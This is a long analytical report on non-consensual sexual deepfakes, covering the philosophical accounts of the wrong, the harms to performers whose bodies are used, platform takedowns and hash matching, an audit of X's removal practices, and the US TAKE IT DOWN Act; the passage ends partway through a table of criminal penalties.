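The argument that a fake intimate image doesn't invade privacy depends on treating privacy as control over information. Some legal scholars disagree, and think a privacy claim would often serve the target better than a defamation claim. On a broader view, privacy includes control over whether other people see you in a sexual way at all, and a convincing fake takes that control away whether or not it is accurate. A woman who wants to prove that a nude isn't her may also have to say how her real body differs, and so lose some control over private information too.

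Koplin and Bhatia still condemn the images, including those made for private use. They argue that people have an interest in how others depict and see them, and that a vivid picture can distort someone's view of a person more than a passing thought would. Many people find it devastating to learn that others are viewing such images of them, and Koplin and Bhatia think this is reason enough to condemn the images.

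### Is a private fake just a fantasy?

The hardest objection concerns fakes that nobody shares, a problem the philosopher Carl Öhman calls the "pervert's dilemma". Most people don't think it seriously wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about someone. Making a deepfake for one's own use looks, on its own, rather similar, so it is hard to say why it would be wrong if the fantasy is permissible.

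In one of the Reddit discussions, a man wrote that he had used AI to put the face of a woman he liked onto performers' bodies. He said he had neither shared nor kept the images, but felt so guilty that he had thought of ending his life. He wanted to apologise but feared that telling her would only hurt her.

If his account is true, the woman has suffered no distress, loss of reputation or extortion, and an apology would cause the first harm she felt. Anyone who thinks he wronged her needs a reason that doesn't depend on her finding out.

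The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* points to the risk of publicity as a difference between a sexual deepfake and a private fantasy, since a file can leak. This risk is real, as many of the bystanders in Le and Döring's sample found the images on a partner's or relative's device. But the argument is weaker once the maker has deleted the file, and it also applies to a nude painting, which can become public too.

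Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that anyone who uses a person, their likeness or their photograph to make pornography needs that person's consent. Without consent, the wrong is complete when the image exists, so it doesn't depend on risk. The argument applies to face swaps, which use both a person's likeness and their photographs, but not to fantasies, which produce no image. Nor does it apply to watching a performer who resembles someone the viewer knows, because nobody has made an image of that person. It gives the intuitive answer in the Reddit case, though a sceptic will ask why producing an image should matter so much if nobody else ever sees it.

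Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that a deepfake can be wrong even if it causes no harm, because its maker takes over an authority that the person depicted should have over their own image. Similarly, a trespasser who walks through an empty house and leaves no trace has still used it without permission. But the argument seems to apply to any face swap, including a harmless film joke. Benn avoids this by requiring consent only for pornography, but then has to explain what makes sexual images special.

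Öhman answers that sexual deepfakes should be judged as a practice rather than as single images. He argues that, against a background of inequality and violence against women, this practice treats women as available to men, so a deepfake isn't comparable to an isolated daydream. Mahr makes a similar argument about gendered power. The figures on gender support the factual premise of this account, but they don't prove that each private image contributes to the inequality. The account also does little to explain the complaint of a man whom scammers blackmail with a fake.

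| Account | What the maker does wrong | Covers a labelled fake? | Covers a fake nobody discovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Spreads a damaging falsehood | Usually not | No |
| Privacy, as control of information | Reveals personal facts | No | No |
| Distress and distorted views | Hurts the target or changes how others see her | Yes | Only through the maker's own view of her |
| Consent or authority | Uses her likeness without permission | Yes | Yes |
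| Degradation of women as a group | Adds to a practice that subordinates women | Yes | Yes, if private images count as part of the practice |

More than one of these accounts can be true at once, since a single video can be a lie, a humiliation and a use of someone's face without consent. In ordinary cases, where the target finds out or the images spread, which account is right makes little difference to whether the maker did wrong. It matters more when the maker keeps the video secret, and when judging people who only watch.

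Public opinion is milder about watching sexual deepfakes than about making or sharing them. Brigham, Wei and colleagues surveyed 315 Americans for *Violation of my body*. Respondents strongly opposed making sexual deepfakes of a person without consent and opposed sharing them even more, but some thought it more acceptable to seek them out. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, gave 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States a series of scenarios and found that their judgments also depended on who the target was and how someone used the images. Someone who watches an existing fake hasn't used anyone's photographs, so the argument from consent applies to them less directly than to the maker. But the target may not care about the distinction, since each new viewer is another person who has seen the fake.

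## What harm is done to the performer whose body is used?

In a sexual face swap, a stranger puts the target's face over that of a performer who did what the video shows, usually for pay. The target never did it, so the two women have different complaints, and far fewer people have asked performers about theirs.

In May 2026, Jessica Klein reported in MIT Technology Review on "Jennifer" (a pseudonym), a New York psychotherapist who made pornographic videos in her early twenties. When Jennifer took a research job at a non-profit in 2023, she ran her new professional headshot through a facial recognition program to see whether it would find the videos. It found some of them, along with one that had somebody else's face on her body. At first she thought it showed a different person, but then she recognised a garish background from a video she had shot around 2013.

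The program had matched her because the altered face still had her cheekbones, brow and chin. The swap had either replaced only the middle of her face or carried some of her features over into the new one. "It's like I'm wearing somebody else's face like a mask," she said.

Another performer, Raquel Roper, objected during the first wave of deepfakes, after somebody put a famous singer's face on Roper's body in one of her videos. *In Our Own Image*, a talk on consent by the MIT computer scientist Zong (2019), quotes Roper's complaint that the swap had turned her work into something she "didn't want it to be". Zong adds that neither woman had consented or had any legal recourse.

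People were replacing performers' faces in pornography before deepfake software existed. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told MIT Technology Review that many clients have come to him about this since he opened his practice in 2006. The first client was searching online for a film actress when she found her own pornography with the actress's face on it.

### Nobody has counted the performers

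No published survey appears to have measured how many performers this happens to, or how it affects them. The evidence is mostly journalism and testimony. Silverstein says the use of performers' bodies in deepfakes "happens all the time", but the people he hears from are those who have a problem. *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, draws on 25 victims' accounts, only some of them from sex workers. Its reporter also works for a sex workers' rights alliance, which probably helped her find people willing to talk but also means she is not a neutral observer.

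The large surveys of the public don't show how many performers are affected. In the ten-country survey, a performer and a target could both have answered that somebody had made a deepfake video of them, so the results don't separate the two groups. Almost all of the roughly 43,000 videos in the MrDeepFakes data must have needed footage of a performer, but makers could reuse a clip, so the number of performers might be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands. Sophie Maddocks, the researcher whom Reissman interviewed, said only that sex workers "anecdotally appear to be at increased risk" of image-based sexual abuse, and called for more research.

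The rest of this section relies heavily on testimony, which is good evidence of what the harm is like but weak evidence of how common or severe it usually is.

### Two people, two complaints

Samantha Cole, who broke the deepfakes story in 2017, argues in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* that there are "at least two people in every deepfake". She observes that news coverage treats the person whose face is used as the only victim. The performer is almost always a porn worker, who carefully chooses who she shares her body with.

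The accounts of wrongdoing that philosophers and lawyers developed for the target fit the performer differently.

| | Target | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| What is false in the video | Her body and her actions | Her face |
| Who is likely to recognise her | Anyone who knows her face | She herself, her fans, recognition software |
| Complaint that the video lies about her | Strong if viewers believe it | Weak, since she did perform the scene |
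| Complaint that it reveals her body | Weak, since the body isn't hers | Weak if she chose to publish the footage |
| Complaint that somebody used her without consent | Strong | Strong |
| Effect on income | Indirect, through her reputation | Direct, if she sells the footage |

Koplin and Bhatia argue that the body in a face-swapped video reveals nothing about the target. That argument doesn't carry over to the performer, because the video shows true and intimate facts about her. She had usually shown them to paying viewers already, but if she didn't choose to publish them, her privacy claim is much stronger. Vice reported that one company whose images ended up in a dataset for making AI pornography had to pay almost $13 million to 22 women who appeared in its videos.

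Lack of consent is the strongest objection for both the performer and the woman whose face is used. Benn's principle that making pornography of someone requires their consent covers both women equally directly, because the maker turns a recording of the performer into new pornography. The principle applies even if the performer had never kept her body private.

### What did she agree to?

A performer who films a scene agrees to particular acts with particular people, and to a company or website publishing the result. She also accepts some risks. An adult creator named Ali told the student newspaper The Link, in *Rising use of deepfakes threatens online sex workers*, that people in her work have to be "okay with the risk of exposure", meaning that the wrong person might see their videos. She was still worried about people using her content for deepfakes, because a face swap turns the video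 she made into a different one.

Contracts can seem to give publishers broad rights to the footage. Silverstein says that those signed before AI might let the publisher do anything with the content, using any technology that existed then or was discovered later. Klein points out that this seemed harmless when producers were moving from videotape to DVD, because the new format delivered the same scene.

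Such a clause also covers only the publisher, not a stranger who copies the clip from a website, which seems to be how most makers get their footage. When a studio produces the pornography, it may own the copyright. In R Street Institute's *Selling AI-generated fake porn is (probably) a good way to get sued*, a lawyer describes the strange result that the original video's maker can demand the removal of the face-swapped version on a ground unrelated to the woman whose face is in it. A performer who doesn't own her scenes is in a similar position to that woman.

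In Zong's view, a person's consent covers only the uses that person could expect. His example is Lena Forsen, whose 1972 Playboy photograph became a standard test picture for image-processing software. She had agreed to publication, but she couldn't have agreed to a use that nobody had imagined. When she later attended a conference in the field, some scientists who had looked at her picture for 25 years were surprised that she was a real person. She also couldn't withdraw the picture, because nobody can delete every copy of a published file.

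Taken literally, this test is too strict. Nobody who makes a film can foresee every review, documentary or joke that will borrow a clip from it, and most of those uses wrong no one. The test works better combined with Benn's principle. Agreeing to make one piece of pornography isn't agreeing to let others make a new one out of it, unless the performer could reasonably have expected that. A compilation of a studio's own scenes would probably pass, because performers know that studios sell compilations, but a face swap of a scene from 2013 would fail, because the performer could not reasonably have expected it.

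Mainstream actors have made much the same argument. In 2019 David White, who led the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wrote that actors had long given one performance and later discovered that the filmmaker had used a body double or special effects to make them appear nude. Jennifer's face was replaced instead of her body, but in both cases somebody changed the performance afterward.

Performers aren't necessarily against altered images of themselves. In LADbible's *Adult worker of 30 years speaks out on new ‘disturbing’ trend*, a sex worker called Melissa says that about four clients a month ask whether they can use her face for AI content. Although these clients ask first, she objects to their treating this like an ordinary custom order, and sees a "huge difference" between choosing to sell something and having others replicate it endlessly without her. Even if a performer agrees to a face swap,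 the maker still needs the consent of the person whose face is added.

### Part of somebody else's abuse

Jennifer, a performer whose body was used in face-swapped pornography, described "a really terrible feeling, knowing that you are part of somebody else's abuse", and compared the experience to a new form of sexual violence. She had done nothing to the person whose face was on her body, but her work was used to humiliate them, which is a complaint only the performer can have.

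Anne Craanen, who researches gender-based violence at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), uses the term "embodied harms" for the physical and psychological damage that online material can do. According to ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), these include self-censorship and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with how one's body looks. The term should apply to performers too, since a woman has good reason to be disturbed by seeing her own body under a stranger's face. But Craanen is referring to the people whose faces appear when she describes victims who feel silenced and withdraw from public life. Klein acknowledges that there has been less research on the effects on people whose bodies are used.

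A performer may also be linked to acts or people she would refuse. Octavia Red, another performer, told MIT Technology Review that she doesn't do a certain kind of scene but is sure many deepfakes show her doing it. She fears that fans will come to expect such scenes from her. Here she is also the target, since the fakes would show her face.

A performer's public image is part of her work, which makes it a natural target for scammers to imitate. One scammer used an AI imitation of Tanya Tate, a longtime adult creator, to court a fan, who sent $20,000 and was upset to find that the real Tate didn't know him. She later learned of several other victims, some of whom blamed her for their losses and posted false statements about her. When she reported one of them for harassment, the police told her that he was exercising his freedom of speech.

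### What if nobody can recognise her?

One could object that the performer loses nothing if the swap happens to make her anonymous. Her face is gone, the title names someone else, and a viewer who has never seen her work learns nothing about her.

Performers can often be recognised even after their faces are replaced. Silverstein says that devoted fans know performers' tattoos, scars and birthmarks, and quickly tell them when a deepfake appears. The setting can also identify someone. Ashley Suarez, a model who promotes products online, filmed many of her TikTok videos at her parents' house. In *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024), she says that people who knew those videos recognised the background when an account reposted her footage with another face.

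Recognition software makes anonymity even less likely. A search using an ordinary work photograph of Jennifer found a video in which somebody had replaced her face. The altered video probably added little to her exposure, because the same search also found her original videos. It would matter more to a performer who had managed to get her old videos removed, since it could still lead an employer to her.

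For some people, exposure is dangerous. AlgorithmWatch interviewed Annie, a non-binary sex worker from Poland, whose former girlfriend sent nudified pictures of Annie to their family and revealed that Annie did sex work. The images spread, and because the original photos showed parts of Annie's home and neighbourhood, people worked out the address. Annie had to move and spent months in unstable housing. Although Annie's case involved nudified photos, a face swap also leaves the background in place.

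A performer who recognises herself can be distressed even if nobody else recognises her, as Jennifer was before anyone else had pointed out the video. Her distress matters, and she is right about what happened, so it counts against the objection.

Performers cannot always tell whether a body is theirs, however. Silverstein says that makers now sometimes erase a birthmark or change the size of a body part. When clients tell him that a body looks like theirs and he asks how they know, they say "it just does". Some of them must be right, but others may be looking at another performer or at a body generated by software. Clients who are mistaken are still distressed, even though nobody has used their work.

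Courts and police need more than a performer's feeling that the body in a video is hers. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says that without unique markers, US law doesn't really treat such a video as an invasion of anyone's privacy. Laura, a British sex worker interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, found a faked picture of herself kissing somebody famous. The police told her they could do little because they couldn't know whether an AI-generated photo really showed her. Lack of proof is a poor reason to think that nothing happened to a performer, because the better the maker hides her, the harder it is for her to prove anything.

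The last possibility is that nobody, including the performer, ever recognises her. She then suffers no distress or exposure, though she may still lose money. People who think the wrong lies in the lack of consent would say the maker has still wronged her, while those who think it lies in distress would not. They disagree in the same way about a secret fake of the target.

### Her work in somebody else's shop

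The clearest cases of financial harm involve an invented face. In spring 2024, 404 Media reported that people running Instagram accounts for AI-generated models were copying videos of real models and sex workers, adding the invented face, and using the result to sell subscriptions. One account had 94,000 followers and charged $5 a month. Another had 258,000 and charged $20. Each account put the same face on stolen videos of several women.

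These videos are an exception to Cole's count of two people, because the performer may be the only real person in them. Under a rule that protects only people whose faces appear, they would have no victim. The performer need not be famous. One guide to the practice, on a video channel with 135,000 subscribers, took its footage from a woman with just over 2,000 followers.

If one follower in a thousand subscribed, the first account would earn $470 a month and the second $5,160, before fees. The women in the footage wouldn't necessarily have earned that money, since the subscribers might never have found them, but they had paid to produce the footage. Allie Eve Knox, an adult creator, told MIT Technology Review that independent performers pay for equipment and locations, then spend hours on editing and marketing.

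Suarez had posted videos of dresses and hairstyles, and an impostor used them to collect gifts from fans and to make money from pornography. She called the police, reported the account to Instagram, deleted her own accounts and began seeing a therapist. She then hired a company to find and remove the copies for $2,000 to $3,000 a month, which put her family into debt before they negotiated a lower price.

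The head of that company, who sells a remedy for face swaps, told Sternlicht that they had risen 500% in recent months and that creators were losing millions. He did not explain how he got either figure. An anonymous forum user's claim to have made more than $100,000 from face swaps in a few months is just as hard to check. The article has firmer evidence that a copy of another creator's account reached 210,000 followers, about half as many as she had gained over years of posting.

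All the sex workers whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed said they had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise in their usual places. The interviewees had already suffered abuse, so their accounts don't show how many others have cut back on advertising. Trying to get images removed can put sex workers at further risk, because platforms usually ask for identifying information.

### Competing with her own recordings

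Silverstein says that makers now use performers' recognisable bodies less often, because software can invent a body instead. That spares some women Jennifer's experience, but the software may be trained on pornography that includes their recordings. A performer who suspects this can rarely prove it, because these systems are a "black box", as Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review.

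Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thinks training AI generators on performers' recordings raises a question of consent even if courts decide it is legal. Jennifer calls the risks from AI "retroactively placed", since they arose after she filmed. The wrong seems smaller than in a face swap, because each recording contributes only a little to any one picture and viewers don't see her. But the threat to her income could be greater, because a generator can keep producing new scenes.

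The trade in AI pornography is growing, and Global Voices' *AI porn isn’t regulated* (2026) reports that a single site for generating it had 8.57 million visitors in January. XBIZ's *Porn Piracy* (2026), from the adult industry's trade press, lists generative AI among the pirates' tools, alongside bots and programs that copy websites. Reba Rocket, an executive at a company that removes pirated videos for performers, recalls an AI creator who boasted that AI girls will do whatever a customer wants and "don't say no", terms on which a performer who sets limits can't compete.

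None of this measures how much income performers have lost to generators. Many visitors to generator sites may never have paid for pornography, and customers of sex workers often value dealing with a real person. Some performers have also tried licensing AI doubles that fans pay to chat with. Kiki Daire told Klein that under her contract with one such site, she owned her AI likeness and could act against copies. The site closed several months later. Rachael Cavalli, who had signed with a similar service, said she didn't have time to look for every company that had used her image.

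Jennifer says she wouldn't have made pornography if she had known what the technology would do. She now does sex work in person, which she considers "not necessarily safer", but she feels better able to manage the risks.

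## Do platforms remove the images, and how fast?

Social networks let users report images and have reputations to protect. But the owners of sites built for sexual face swaps want the videos to stay up, so removal there usually depends on outsiders, such as the companies that keep the sites online.

### Closing a site

After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, many of its users moved to MrDeepFakes. By late 2023, that site had nearly seven times as many member profiles as the Reddit forum once had subscribers. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because people abandon profiles without deleting them, but the ban clearly didn't end the activity.

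The operators of MrDeepFakes closed the site in early May 2025, after seven years. They wrote in a notice that a "critical service provider", which they did not name, had withdrawn for good. The site had blocked visitors from Britain since April 2024, after a proposal there to outlaw making such videos. The provider may have left because journalists in several countries were investigating the site. Within days of the closure, they named a man they linked to it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points to another possible cause. On 28 April, a week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove such images.

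The two researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two pornography sites that they don't name. On each site, they compared the sections for fakes with a weighted mix of ordinary pornography sections. They chose weights that made the mix closely track the fakes before 28 April, then used the mix to estimate what would have happened without the new law and the closure. Statisticians call this method synthetic control.

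Activity did not fall overall. On the first site, the fakes section averaged 737 more posts a week than estimated. On the second, the section for AI-generated images received 103 more, while sections labelled "fakes" and "celebrities" showed no clear change. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,300 more. The researchers read a random 1,000 of that board's opening posts and classed 86% as requests for sexual fakes.

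They then reran the calculation on each ordinary section, as though the law and the closure had affected that one instead. On the first site, the fakes section differed from its estimate more sharply than any of the other 26 sections did, a ranking that would happen by chance 3.7% of the time. 4chan had only ten sections to rank, so that probability could not be lower than 10% there.

It is less certain that these were MrDeepFakes users looking for another site, because the researchers did not follow individual users. AI image tools also kept improving in 2025, which would increase the number of fakes but not the amount of ordinary pornography, so some of the gap between the two would probably have opened without the closure. On the first site, the gap opened in mid-March, weeks before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users there may have anticipated the American law or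 reacted to a British deadline for platforms on 16 March. Some users do pay attention to these laws. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, includes a 4chan conversation in which somebody compared the British and American acts.

The numbers also look too large to be explained by migration alone. MrDeepFakes had gained an average of about 145 videos a week up to late 2023. The first site's increase was five times that, though a post there can be a single picture rather than a video.

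None of these figures counts viewers, and the closure may have cost makers some of their audience even if they went on posting elsewhere.

Governments can also take away a site's address. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of sites that had published fake nude and sexual images, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure breaks every existing link to the site, but the operators may still have the files and can reopen under another domain.

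### Search results and app stores

A search engine can stop listing a page that hosts a video, though it can't delete the video from another site. Delisting addresses one of the harms that targets fear most. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who studies nudification apps, writes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims worry the images will come up whenever anyone looks them up online, including employers and new partners.

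Google can make these images harder to find in two ways. By May 2024 it was moving deepfake pornography sites lower in its rankings, which affects everyone who searches for the subject. It also takes requests to delist particular pages, and according to Indicator, Google's form lets people state that content falsely shows them in a sexual act or an intimate state. Delisting would solve most of the problem for the European politicians whose names appeared on pages with no fake image of them, but it would do little for a target whose classmates already have the link.

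Removal request forms can be hard to find. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid services, some of which don't specialise in fakes, can push the forms down the search results. A target may therefore pay for help with something she could request for free.

App stores decide which apps phone users can easily install, so they could limit the supply of nudification tools. Indicator checked 16 platforms and apps in May 2026 for a way to report sexual fakes, and only Apple's App Store had none. Customers could report an app for "pornography" but had no option for fakes of real people, and Apple did not reply to Indicator's questions. Removing an app does not take down the images people have already made with it.

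### How hash matching works

Social networks can block some images before anyone sees them. They use hash matching, which recognises copies of a known image by a short digital fingerprint called a hash. StopNCII is a service that collects hashes from adults. A similar American service for images of under-18s is called Take It Down, like the Act, but is separate from it. StopNCII works in five steps:

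1. The target selects the image on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates the hash. The image never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies.
4. Each company calculates hashes for the images on its own service and compares them with the list.
5. When two hashes match closely enough, the company can block the image or check whether it breaks the rules.

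A very simple hash shows what "closely enough" means. The software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 digits. Saving the picture again at a lower quality might change two or three digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32, the number expected by chance. A company might treat two pictures as copies if eight or fewer digits differ.

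An altered copy escapes detection when the changes affect more digits of its hash than the limit allows. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls hash matching a partial solution for this reason. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says that this kind of hashing can detect altered copies. Both can be right, since detection depends on the size of the change and the limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also blocks more innocent pictures.

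Hash matching misses a newly made fake because its hash isn't on the list. A fake made from another photo of the target, or another clip, will have a completely different hash. Ding and Suresh argue that measures aimed only at distribution leave an "unimpeded stream" of new images for survivors to take down.

A simple system might also make the opposite error and block the performer's own lawful scene if the target put the fake on the list, because most of the picture comes from that scene. If the face fills 5% of a frame, it covers about three of the 64 squares, so the hashes of the altered and original frames would differ by only a few digits. Human review could prevent the wrongful block, and more detailed hashes might too. No study appears to have measured how often it happens.

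### The audit of X

In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, tested how X (formerly Twitter) responded to reports of nude images. To avoid posting real intimate images, they used AI to generate nude pictures of five fictional women, then used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, for a total of 50 posts.

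After at least ten days the researchers reported the posts, writing as the women in them. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law under which platforms remove material when a copyright owner complains. The messages were as similar as the forms allowed, but in the nudity reports the woman wrote that the photo was of her, and in the copyright reports she wrote that she owned the copyright to it. The researchers then watched the posts for 21 days.

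| | Copyright notices | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts that X removed | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's rules said it would permanently suspend the original poster of such an image, but X did not even notify the five accounts in the nudity group.

The 25 removals were probably about five separate decisions, because X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other. Even with only five decisions for each type of report, all five removals would fall on the copyright side by chance only about once in 250 tries.

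A better objection is that X asked for an official identity document on its nudity form, which a fictional woman can't have, so a real victim might have had more success getting the images removed. That could explain a refusal, but X never responded. The posts averaged only eight views, and X might have acted faster on a post that was spreading. The audit covers one company in one year, before any federal law required platforms to remove these images.

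In early trials, the researchers found that reporting one copy of a picture left the others up, even on the same account. A short copyright message didn't work either, and X wanted more detail. A target filing her first notice might have to try more than once.

No newer audit appears to have repeated the test. Qiwei and colleagues' paper was due to appear at a computing conference in October 2026, but it reports the same 2024 experiment. Fontana and colleagues, who studied Grok's images on X, rely on the paper when they ask for a dedicated way to report AI-generated sexual images and a way to spot repeated attacks on the same person.

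### Why copyright favours whoever owns the base video

X acted on the copyright notices because ignoring them could be expensive. A platform that removes material promptly after a valid notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement. X faced no such pressure over intimate images in 2024, because no federal law required platforms to remove those of adults, and another law shielded them from liability for most of what their users posted.

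Copyright usually belongs to whoever made the recording, so in a face swap the owner of the base video has the strongest claim. The software uses the target's photos to learn her face, but they don't appear in the finished video.

| Image | Who could normally send a copyright notice |
|---|---|
| Face swap in a studio's pornography | The studio |
| Face swap in a performer's self-published video | The performer |
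| Nudified selfie | The target |
| Nudified photo that somebody else took | The photographer |
| Fully generated image | Often nobody |

A studio may decide that a notice isn't worth the trouble, and if it does send one, the target benefits by accident.

In the audit, X accepted ownership claims over computer-generated pictures of women who did not exist, so it evidently didn't check the claims closely. A target could in principle claim to own a studio's footage, but US law makes people liable for damages if they knowingly lie in a copyright notice. Honest notices are risky too, because X gives the complainant's full name and street address to the person who posted the image. For someone whose harasser is a former partner or a stranger making threats, that could be worse than leaving the picture up.

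### Payment firms and model hosts

Payment firms can make it harder to earn money from these images, though they never handle the images themselves. Civitai, a model-sharing site, lost a mainstream payment processor and turned to cryptocurrency, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. They attribute the site's rule changes in spring 2025 to an expectation of closer legal scrutiny.

Earlier research found that payment restrictions did little to deter sites and creators, who switched to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency, or arranged payment elsewhere. These restrictions probably matter more to nudification sites, whose customers may not own any cryptocurrency, and hardly at all to the 4chan creators who work for free.

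*It Takes a Forum* recommends stricter regulation of payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services, because so much of the trade passes through them. It also proposes addressing uneven moderation, which lets users move to wherever the rules are weakest. File-sharing services deserve more attention than they get, because posts on the first site in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study often link to files stored elsewhere. A forum can therefore delete the post while the video stays online.

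### The 48-hour duty

Until 2026, platforms in the United States could mostly choose how to handle reports of intimate images of adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, and gave platforms one year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

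According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the duty applies to websites, online services and apps that serve the public and meet one of two tests. The first covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' own material, such as messages, videos or games. The second covers services that publish non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business, a clause the FTC quoted in warning letters to nudification sites.

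Email and broadband providers are exempt, and so are sites that mainly publish material they choose themselves, such as a news site with a comment section. Non-profit organisations have to comply too, according to the law firm Wiley in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the test applies to each service rather than to the whole company, so a shop that also runs a discussion forum may have duties for the forum. A search engine doesn't obviously meet either test, but Google offers a removal form.

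A valid request has four parts, as Orrick lists them:

- a signature, which can be electronic, from the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The list is shorter than what X asked for in 2024. The person doesn't have to provide an identity document or home address, or own the copyright. They must be identifiable by a face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, so a performer with a visible tattoo, as well as the target, might be able to file a request.

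Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC tells businesses that people don't have to report each copy separately, which should fix the problem the Michigan researchers had with duplicates on X. Orrick points out that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable efforts. The word "identical" also excludes altered copies and new fakes of the same person. The FTC asks platforms to consider using hashing to keep removed images from coming back, and sharing the hashes with StopNCII.

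The FTC also wants platforms to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a tracking number, and tell people the outcome. Wiley's lawyers note that some of the FTC chairman's guidance goes beyond the plain text of the Act, so a platform might dispute it in court.

A violation can cost up to $53,088. If the FTC treated every ignored request as a separate violation, ignoring 25 reports, as X did in the audit, could cost up to about $1.3 million. That is a small sum for a large platform, but it would receive far more than 25 reports.

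Qiwei and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a platform could meet the 48-hour deadline after most viewers had already seen the image. The 48 hours also start only when somebody reports the image. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), a study of illegal content in general, criticises the removal times that platforms publish in Europe for leaving out the time before anyone reports the content. In the copyright half of the Michigan experiment, X removed the pictures about 20 hours after they were reported, but they had already been online for 17 to 19 days.

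### False requests and over-removal

The main criticism of the Act is that it encourages platforms to delete too much. Pfefferkorn argues that a platform risks penalties for leaving up an image it should have removed, but is immune if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act sets no penalty for false requests and doesn't require platforms to let the uploader appeal, whereas copyright law gives the uploader a way to contest a removal.

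Pfefferkorn expects the harm to fall mainly on sex workers, queer and trans people, and political speech. A performer's consensual video looks much like a non-consensual one to a moderator with two days to decide, and someone who dislikes her could request its removal by claiming to be her or her agent. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, with platforms close to the administration, particularly X, facing few consequences.

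Some of these objections have reasonable answers. Complainants must sign the request and give contact details, which should discourage casual abuse, though not a determined liar. Platforms can also offer appeals voluntarily. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* (Branum, 2025) argues that platforms should do more than the law requires.

The audit is the most convincing reply, because X removed nothing when the law didn't require it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the audit's lead author as saying, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." But the researcher warned that fast compulsory removals could take down other material, and said the law leaves survivors to search for the images, report them and start again when they reappear. Pfefferkorn, one of the Act's sharper critics, agrees that the removal duty could do a lot of good. She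 thinks victims' requests may be the only way for a platform to tell abuse from consensual pornography.

The Act can also lead to too few removals. Pfefferkorn notes that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie technically fall outside its definition of an intimate image. X would therefore have no duty under the Act to remove most of the bikini edits that Grok posted in January 2026, though it could remove them under its own rules.

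### Are platforms complying?

In the best available check, Indicator reviewed the same 16 platforms and apps three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, looking for ways to report a sexual fake. By the deadline, all except Apple had one. X, which already had a form in 2024, had added an option that mentions the Act by name. For five of the 16, Indicator found no reporting link for people without an account, although two of those five promised one from 19 May. Meta's head of women's safety said the company had been compliant for months. Nobody has yet tested whether these forms lead to removals.

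The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, the week before the deadline, and opened a complaints website on the day itself. On 20 May, according to Orrick, it sent warning letters about apparent violations to a dozen companies, which it didn't name. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), from September, explains how to complain about a platform that has missed the 48-hour limit. The agency does not appear to have announced a case against any platform under this duty by early December 2026. That could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations take longer than six months, or that the agency isn't pressing hard.

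Platforms could settle much of this by publishing their own figures, but the Act doesn't require them to. Pfefferkorn has asked them to report how many requests they receive and reject, how long removals take, and how many removals they later reverse. The number rejected as invalid would give some idea of how common false claims are, and the reversals would show how often a platform had deleted something it shouldn't have.

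## Who can be punished or sued, and whom does the law protect?

Taking a video down doesn't punish the person who made it. Whether that person has committed a crime depends on where they live and what they did with the file. A man who makes a sexual face swap of a colleague and shows it to nobody could be imprisoned for up to seven years in South Korea or six months in England. The main US federal law doesn't cover him.

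Legislatures have had to decide separately about making these images, asking for them, sharing them, threatening to share them, and possessing or watching them. The maximum prison terms below are for images of adults.

| Law | Making without sharing | Sharing | Possessing or watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | 2 years | Not covered |
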